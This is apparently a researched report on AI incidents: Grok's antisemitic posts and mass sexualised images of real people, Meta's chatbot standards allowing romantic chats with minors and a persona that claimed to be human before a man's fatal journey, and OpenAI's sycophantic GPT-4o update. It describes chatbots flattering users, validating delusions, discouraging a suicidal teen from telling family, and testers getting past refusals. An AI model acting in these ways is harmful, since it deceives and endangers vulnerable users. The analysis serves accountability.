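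Publishing Grok's prompt partly helped outsiders monitor its instructions. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, and several reporters quickly noticed the July change, and Fortune (2025) described it on July 8. But the code added the retired instructions separately, so anyone who checked the published prompt that day would probably have read something different from what Grok was following.

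The promised review had a similar gap, because it covered edits to the prompt and these instructions came back through a code update. xAI did not say in its explanation whether anyone had reviewed that update. A reviewer who compared the model's full input before and after the update would have seen eleven extra lines. Review might not have stopped the "politically incorrect" line, however, because it stops changes that a company doesn't want, and Musk had publicly asked for a less politically correct Grok.

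Testing before release had the best chance of catching the problem. xAI said it normally tested changes to @grok before release, and that tests of a new model included red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers) and trials with the kinds of people who post on X. Either xAI didn't run such tests on the code update or the tests missed the problem. xAI later confirmed its fix by simulating the threads that had triggered the posts, so it probably could have run a similar test before release.

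xAI said it noticed the antisemitic posts on the morning of 8 July, but Grok kept replying until after 3 PM.

In its July apology, xAI said it had deleted the retired instructions, rebuilt the system, and added monitoring tools and pre-release processes for @grok. Less than six months later, the same account was editing photographs to undress the people in them.

### Sexualised images of real people

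In late December 2025, X users began asking @grok to alter photographs of women and children, and it posted the results publicly. Bouchaud (2026) found in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, that 97.5% of people who tagged Grok in a reply were replying to someone else's post. Some teenagers had asked for harmless edits of their own pictures, such as being turned into a ballerina. Other users then asked Grok to show them in bikinis, an SS uniform or explicit sexual poses, and it complied in every case Bouchaud documented. The sample, from five months after the July apology, also contained Nazi and Islamic State propaganda.

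Demand jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before he shared it and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. The New York Times article also reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) includes a fourth count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

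| Source | Period and material | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January; 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January; 525,000 images | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January; random sample of 20,000 | About 65% sexualised, or some 3 million; about 23,000 of children |
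| Oh, in Bloomberg Law | 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexualised or "nudifying" images an hour |

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. The Center counted images of men as well as women, and included swimwear. Its figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud, who looked mostly at the days before the surge, found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing among 20,000. Even the lowest estimate of sexualised images is very large. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

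Heavier use explains the jump in the number of images, but not why Grok carried out so many of the requests. More than half of Bouchaud's images showed people in minimal clothing, and most of the period they cover came before Musk's post. xAI had also had a warning from an earlier incident, listed on the AI Incident Database's *xAI* page, in which Grok's image tool reportedly produced nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift without an explicit request. The database lists the millions of images from December and January as one incident with 29 reports, compared with 34 for the July posts.

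X first blamed its users, warning in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 8 January it limited image creation on X to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. On 14 January it barred requests to Grok's X account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the new limits did not apply to Grok's app or website.

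Explicit material was still on the platform in June, after those restrictions, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). A month later, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation in January that could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. In October it began deciding whether X had broken the law. By then it had found that some users who hadn't verified their age could reach pornography on X, a problem the company has since fixed. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, also reports that Grok had still generated sexualised images when users said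 the people shown had not consented.

The European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. One question is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) began a separate privacy inquiry in February. French authorities raided X's Paris offices, and Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok (European Business Magazine, *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok's Sexualised AI Deepfakes*).

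The Commission had still not decided its case when the EU's ban on "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that xAI removed Grok's guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. This claim about motive is hard to prove from outside the company. She draws firmer evidence from X's three annual risk reports. None of them assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

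## Meta's written rules for chatbot conversations with minors

xAI said that it never intended the posts it apologised for. Meta couldn't easily say the same in August 2025, because it had written the behaviour that caused the outrage into its own rules. On 14 August Reuters revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. It covered Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the chief ethicist, according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*.

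### What the standards allowed

The rule that drew the most criticism allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Other passages let a chatbot praise a child's looks, and one example concerned an eight-year-old. The standards prohibited chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but Meta offers its chatbots only to people aged 13 and older. Reuters quoted no matching limit for teenagers.

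The standards banned hate speech but allowed statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic. A chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people but could not use openly dehumanising language, as The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) explains.

The medical rules mostly regulated phrasing. A chatbot could not give definitive health advice using phrases such as "I recommend". But it could tell someone that advanced colon cancer is usually treated with healing crystals, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate" (quoted in Horwitz, 2025, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*). A chatbot could also write an article falsely claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, if it added a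 disclaimer.

The rules on images of celebrities were stricter. They told staff to treat requests for naked images of Taylor Swift as ones to reject outright, and suggested answering another sexualised request with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Given this level of detail, the people who wrote the rules had probably thought about the examples involving children too.

### From a written rule to a chatbot's answers

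Companies usually use such a document at several stages. Contractors use it to label or rate sample answers, and engineers train the model and its filters on those labels. Red-teamers use it to decide whether an answer they have provoked counts as a violation. Managers can then check the share of violations before releasing a product. Reuters established only that Meta's staff and contractors used the standards when building and training its AI products. Senator Edward Markey (2025) later asked Meta whether its red-teamers had access to the document and how examples got into it.

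A permissive rule mainly removes a penalty. A contractor who followed Meta's standards would not mark a chatbot down for flirting with a 14-year-old, and a tester would record the answer as a pass. Nobody had to reward such answers, because the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" ones. But if Meta also rewarded answers that kept people talking, training could then push the model towards flirtation.

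Such a rule also takes longer to undo than a bad system prompt. Deleting a passage changes how contractors label new data, but a model already trained on the old labels will behave as before until engineers retrain it or add a filter.

Willison (2025), in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, called documents like this one some of the best documentation of how AI systems can be expected to behave. Even so, a rule that permits an output doesn't prove that any chatbot produced it, and an output doesn't prove that it hurt anyone. The public evidence about Meta goes further for some rules than for others:

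| What the standards permitted | Evidence that chatbots did it | Evidence of harm to a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romantic conversations with minors | Journalists' test chats, some from accounts registered to 13-year-olds | No child identified in the press reports or the New Mexico court's findings |
| Claiming to be human and proposing a meeting (no restriction) | One user's transcript, and a reporter's later test chats | One death, in an accident on the way to a meeting |
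| Demeaning arguments about race | No example in the Reuters report | No example in the Reuters report |
| False medical information | No example in the Reuters report | No example in the Reuters report |

### The Wall Street Journal's test conversations

Evidence about Meta's chatbot conversations with minors became public before the company's written standards did. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) described hundreds of test conversations its reporters had held since January. Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered on Instagram to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. Chatbots that users built from Meta's templates also took part in sexual conversations, and some posed as minors for adult users.

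Meta called the testing manipulative and the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The objection is partly fair, because test chats don't measure how often real teenagers had such conversations. Meta AI also often refused or changed the subject. But testers regularly got around this just by asking it to return to the earlier scene. Meta's own staff had found much the same thing, and one employee wrote that "within a few prompts" the AI would break its rules and produce inappropriate content, even for a user who claimed to be 13.

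That note also suggests that some of these conversations broke even Meta's lenient rules. The company had permitted romantic conversations with minors, and its model often exceeded the remaining limits.

Meta had once been more cautious. In a 2023 competition to make chatbots misbehave, held at the hacker conference Defcon, Meta's chatbot was far less likely to do so than its rivals' but also more boring. According to people familiar with the episode, product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta loosened the limits and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that this would give underage users access to chatbots that would engage in sexual fantasies with children.

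A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. Horwitz, who wrote the Journal article before reporting on the standards for Reuters, cites two people who said Zuckerberg complained in 2024 that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. The two articles may share sources, so the second is weaker confirmation than it looks. But if the account is right, Meta knew how to build a more cautious chatbot and chose not to. The number of users doesn't explain that choice. The Journal also reported that Meta was the only company among its top peers to offer romantic role-play as part of a full range of social interaction.

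Meta made some changes before and after the article. In late 2024, after a long campaign by staff, Zuckerberg approved barring users registered as teenagers from chatbots built by other users. He had earlier vetoed a proposal to limit companionship chatbots to older teens. Meta AI stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over, and Meta's guide for parents described its AI tools as "available to everyone" without mentioning romantic role-play.

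After the Journal shared its findings, Meta blocked sexual role-play between Meta AI and accounts registered to minors. It built a separate version for teenagers that did not go beyond kissing, which is still romantic and so was within the rule that Reuters revealed in August. The block also depended on the age entered on the account. Shortly before the Journal published, testers found that Meta AI still often allowed sexual role-play when a user only said they were underage.

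The AI Incident Database dates its entry on these conversations to 26 April 2025, when the Journal published its article, and treats the August revelations as further reporting on the same incident. Its editors opened separate entries for role-play about suicide and eating disorders with teenagers' accounts (Incident 1200) and for the accidental death of a man who had been talking to the chatbot "Big sis Billie". The conversations and the man's death therefore each add one to the incident count.

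### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke in 2017 and was having bouts of confusion by early 2025. In March 2025 he exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with Big sis Billie, a persona that Meta had created. The persona was based on "Billie", one of 28 characters that Meta launched in 2023, many of them with celebrities. Meta deleted those characters in less than a year but kept a variant of Billie.

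The full transcript is about a thousand words long. According to Horwitz, Wongbandue never asked for romantic role-play. He told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it wrote that it was and gave him an address in New York. A warning that the messages were generated by AI appeared at the top of the chat, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The persona had a blue check mark, which Meta uses to mark authentic profiles, and "AI" in smaller letters below the name.

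On 25 March Wongbandue set off in the dark to catch a train to New York. His family had tried to stop him and called the police. By his wife's account, the officers said they couldn't keep him from leaving, but they persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He fell near a car park in New Brunswick and died three days later. The death certificate lists the cause as blunt force injuries of the neck.

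OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an automated entry, classifies the death as "a direct consequence" of the chatbot's outputs. That is too strong, because although the transcript makes it very likely that the chatbot caused the journey, the frail man's fall in the dark also depended on his health and on chance. The case does seem to meet the AI Incident Database's looser test, since without the chatbot's invitation he would probably not have been hurrying to a train that evening.

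Because he was an adult, his death is less relevant to the rules on children than to a gap elsewhere in the standards. Horwitz found no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. Four months after his death, Meta's personas were still doing both in conversations with a Reuters reporter. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that placing chatbots among people's private messages made them seem more human. Meta declined to comment on the death or on why it allowed chatbots to claim to be real. It said only that the persona was not Kendall Jenner, the model who had lent her likeness to the original Billie, and did not claim to be her.

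### Meta's reply and the changes for teenagers

Meta confirmed that the standards were authentic. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said that Meta's policies prohibited both content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta was still revising the document and declined to release the new version. A representative told Engadget that the passages were hypotheticals, not policy.

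Those explanations are hard to reconcile. Even if the passages were hypothetical, they showed staff and contractors what to accept, which was the document's purpose. The permission for romantic conversations was a general rule with several examples attached, so a single drafting error can't account for it, though approvers may have missed a few bad examples in more than 200 pages.

Meta kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults. It had no comment on the examples about race and the British royal. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would permit some of this material, including the passage on race. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces the content itself. She said the law had not settled the matter,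 but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question".

Meta had received warnings well before the Reuters inquiry. In September 2023, Markey asked the company to keep minors away from its chatbots and inquired whether it had studied their social and emotional effects on younger users. He says that it ignored the question about research. In April 2025, U.S. senators wrote to Zuckerberg that they were "appalled" by the Journal's findings, and criticised Meta's decision to loosen its guidelines. State officials pointed out in the South Carolina Attorney General's letter of May 2025 that nearly a billion people were using Meta's assistant every month. The rule on romantic conversations nonetheless stayed in force until August.

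A bad rule is more dangerous with a billion users, but the number of users is not why Meta wrote or kept it. The Journal reported that chatbots were not yet hugely popular among Meta's three billion users, though companionship was the main use of its AI personas. The most important measure of exposure here is the number of minors who had romantic conversations with those personas, which nobody has published.

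After the Reuters report, U.S. senators wrote to Meta again on 19 August 2025, asking how it would stop its chatbots from producing discriminatory or violent content for children, and how long people under 18 should spend talking to them. On 8 September, Markey requested the standards themselves and renewed the demand that Meta bar minors from its chatbots.

By the end of August, Meta had announced what its spokesperson Stephanie Otway called "interim changes". The company would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and to direct them to professional support where needed. Teenagers would have access only to personas for education and creativity. Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, whereas Meta had previously called only a few passages errors. In October Meta announced new parental controls, and in January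 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready. The suspension met much of the request Markey had made more than two years earlier.

### Documents and rulings from New Mexico

Much of the new evidence in 2026 came from New Mexico, whose attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on its platforms. Axios' *New Mexico emerges as a hub for kids online safety* (2025) noted that Torrez was still collecting documents from Meta in August 2025, after the parties in the large California cases had finished gathering evidence. He could therefore pursue the new revelations about Meta's chatbots.

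The filing that Reuters described in January 2026 contains messages from before and after the companion chatbots' release in early 2024. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not consider it "advisable or defensible" to market romantic chatbots with underage personas to adults. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block such chatbots. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, and expected a backlash.

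Part of the filing supports Meta's defence. According to a message from February 2024, Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and believed that adults should not be able to use underage personas for romance. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, employees wrote that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use. All of this is second-hand, because the filing cites no messages that Zuckerberg wrote. In April 2025 the Journal still found that adults could use underage personas for romance, so Meta either dropped that part of his reported instructions or failed to carry it out.

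The messages make it harder to believe that the passages Reuters found were simply errors. Staff described an approach that ruled out explicit conversations with younger teenagers but allowed romance, and the standards were similar. Allowing romance with minors looks like a product decision that safety staff had opposed, though the wording of particular examples may have been a mistake.

Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified for the state, cited an internal test report dated 6 June 2025. According to *Meta shares truth about troubled AI chatbot*, which relays figures from Axios, the chatbot failed in 66.8% of scenarios about child sexual exploitation. It failed in 63.6% of those about sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and in 54.8% of those about suicide and self-harm. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* presents the results as violations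 of Meta's content policies.

Meta replied that it had halted the product's release because of these tests. If so, Meta's testing could stop a release, and the figures are not evidence of what the public encountered. The figures may also understate the problem. The report dates from two months before Meta revised the standards, and if testers applied the earlier version, they would not have counted a merely romantic conversation with a minor as a failure.

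The trial was mostly about social media. In March 2026 jurors found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. They based the number of violations on how many minors in the state had used Meta's platform but would not have if they had been properly informed of its risks. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, meaning harm to the community as a whole, and ordered it to pay another $567 million.

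New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) devotes one of its 79 paragraphs of factual findings to chatbots. In it, Judge Biedscheid relies on testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions and why this is dangerous for minors. The paragraph calls this misuse, although Meta's own standards had partly permitted it, and does not identify any child harmed by such a conversation. The larger findings of harm rest on other evidence, including notifications, endless scrolling and recommendations that connected adults with children.

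Biedscheid nevertheless ordered restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors. In Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), Torrez counts them among the most important parts of the ruling. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the restrictions apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and that Meta has said it will appeal. Masnick (2026) objects in *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager* that judges lack the expertise to design products. He also notes that Meta had suggested many of the changes in the order and had already made some of them.

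Douek's distinction still matters for future cases. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The New Mexico Department of Justice avoided it by suing over how Meta designed and maintained its products. Biedscheid also wrote that he was not trying to prohibit specific content, and noted that Section 230 and the First Amendment protect it. A chatbot's flirtatious message to a teenager differs from a user's post because Meta's own system writes it, but Biedscheid did not address in his factual findings whether that changes the company's liability.

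Meta has since agreed to a $17.1 billion deal with 29 states that includes reforms to protect children on Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Top Takeaways From Meta's $17B Kid Safety Deal*. The 29-state lawsuit, which had been heading for trial in California, accused Meta of designing features to addict children. It dated from 2023, before Meta released its companion chatbots.

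## OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

Unlike Meta, whose written rules allowed the behaviour that caused the outrage, OpenAI had forbidden it in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that the document includes the instruction "don't be sycophantic". In April 2025 the company nevertheless released an update to GPT-4o that praised almost any idea a user suggested. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More worryingly, users reported that the chatbot supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025).

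### From release to rollback

The company gave a timeline in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its postmortem of 2 May:

- On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began releasing the update, and by Friday all users had it.
- Over the weekend staff watched early usage and feedback. By Sunday they had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as they expected.
- Late on Sunday 27 April they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
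- On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI restored the earlier version for free users first. On 29 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

The new system prompt could only soften the problem. The flattery came from training, so OpenAI had to replace the model to remove it.

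The version OpenAI restored also flattered users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff called the April update HH and the restored version, from late March, GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's postmortem said only that the restored version gave "more balanced responses", which was probably true compared with HH.

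### How the training went wrong

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined them in a single model. During post-training, several reward signals scored the model's answers on criteria such as whether they were correct, safe and helpful, and whether users liked them. The model's behavior depends on the weight of each signal.

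The April update combined changes involving feedback, memory and fresher training data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

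The numbers in this example of how this can happen are invented, because OpenAI has not published its scores or weights. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan and the model can give a candid or a flattering answer. The candid answer gets 0.8 from the main reward, and the flattering one gets 0.5. Engineers then add two signals that track what pleases users, and both give the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

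| Weights in the combined reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| Main reward 75%, one new signal 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 27% |
| Main reward 50%, two new signals 25% each | 0.60 | 0.70 | 73% |

The last column uses a standard idealisation of this kind of training, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. In the table, β is 10 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. In the bottom row, the flattering answer has a reward 0.1 higher than the other answer, so the odds in its favour are e^1, or about 2.7 to 1.

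With either new signal alone, the candid answer still ranks first, so an engineer who tested the two changes separately and checked only which answer ranked first would approve both. But one change already raises the share of flattering answers from 5% to 27%, which a test for sycophancy could have detected.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Under the same idealisation, training makes a model more sycophantic if and only if agreeing with the user's mistake is positively correlated with the weight e^(βr) among the answers the model would have given before training. If the model almost never agreed with the mistake before training, there is little sycophancy to amplify.

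They also measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief or challenge, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. The experiment used neither OpenAI's reward models nor personal conversations, so it supports the mechanism but can't show how strong it was in ChatGPT.

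Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may prefer an answer because it matches what they already believe. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer, as with ChatGPT's thumbs buttons. The researchers haven't tested this.

Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to people's own preferences, which a reward model copies faithfully. This seems closer to what happened in April than Georgetown Law's description of the failure as reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited the feedback mechanism to win superficial approval. The thumbs data probably recorded quite accurately what users liked.

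It is less clear how new the thumbs reward was. OpenAI wrote in the postmortem that the update introduced it, but in its first post, three days earlier, it had described thumbs feedback as one of the signals it uses to teach its models. Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the data in this way for the first time, since it had been collecting the data for a couple of years.

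### Why OpenAI's review missed it

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated "offline" tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the April update's results generally looked good. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

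The company also ran A/B tests, in which staff gave a small group of users the new model and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI treated this as evidence in the update's favour, but the test measured whether the model pleased users, which the new reward had already trained it to do, so it wasn't an independent check and a flattering model could pass it.

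Only OpenAI's "vibe check" raised an alarm. In this check, experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI's account of this warning is much less specific than the one three employees gave the Times. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some felt the model was "slightly off" and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The employees said that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal review.

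The update had good test results, but a few testers had misgivings about it. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". Testers' impressions are often wrong, and a company that acted on all of them would release very little. But these testers had noticed a problem that no other check measured, in behaviour that OpenAI's own rules prohibited.

### The two explanations

In a brief first post late on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to refine its training and system prompts, strengthen safeguards for honesty, expand its tests, and let more users try models before release. It also promised a choice of default personalities. The post didn't mention the A/B tests or the testers who had doubts.

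Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had criticised that post as "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second one and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. It described the training process, the new reward, the missing test and the decision to overrule the testers. OpenAI promised six changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, hallucination and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good.
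- It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before release.
- It would give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing.
- It would improve its offline tests and A/B tests. Elsewhere in the post it said that it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

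These promises address the causes that OpenAI identified. The first is the most important, because a new test makes little difference if good A/B results can still outweigh it. But the postmortem omits the A/B results, including those for the "usage patterns" that OpenAI listed among its measures, and the part that daily return rates played in the decision.

OpenAI also wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Such use may have grown, but the company already had signs of the danger. Gretchen Krueger had warned about it in 2020. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in May 2024, and some outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the early trial ended. The feature prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional wellbeing.

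### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and Altman over his suicide. He died on 11 April after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months, according to Carrier Management (2025). His parents allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement before his safety, as Fortune (2025) reports. They want the court to require age verification, parental controls, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

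OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also said Raine had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it.

The referrals don't resolve the parents' complaint, which is about ChatGPT's other messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged Raine from telling his family. His earlier suicidal thoughts are more relevant to OpenAI's defence because they make it harder to establish what difference the chatbot made, although the safeguards existed for users like him.

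After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In a statement that August, it also described cases where its filters failed to block content because they rated it as less severe than it was. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 120-day plan that OpenAI announced in early September. OpenAI was beginning to pass conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently.

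Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November. Four concern deaths by suicide. In the other three, the users themselves say ChatGPT caused delusions, accompanied in two cases by suicidal thoughts. The plaintiffs' lawyers summarise all eight cases in a petition included with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). They blame several features of GPT-4o, including its memory of intimate details, humanlike manner, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy". On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought twelve such cases together. OpenAI supported this, and Raine's father opposed it.

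In another suit, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a part when a man named Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. They allege that he was already mentally unstable when OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The coordinated California cases have moved slowly, and in August 2026 a judge was still approving the legal team that would lead them (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

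State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated complaints on 14 October. Four more people filed private suits the same day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the states' complaints with their earlier claims against Meta. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They cite the models' sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

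### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI on 27 October 2025, estimates how many users show signs of serious distress. It also reports how clinicians compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from an updated GPT-5, by then the default model.

| Sign in the conversation | Users in a given week | Messages | Reduction in undesired answers, GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
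| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the three figures can't simply be added together.

OpenAI warns that small changes in method could alter these estimates considerably because the conversations are rare. If its detector wrongly flagged one in 2,000 users who were not in distress, those errors alone would come to 0.05% of users, most of the figure for psychosis and mania. The detector also misses some real cases. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since 5–15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

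The estimates don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because someone in a manic episode may use it without getting worse and may even get useful advice. They also don't measure the effect of the April update, because OpenAI analysed the sample after releasing GPT-5 in August. Publishing the estimates may still have made OpenAI look worse than competitors that never made any.

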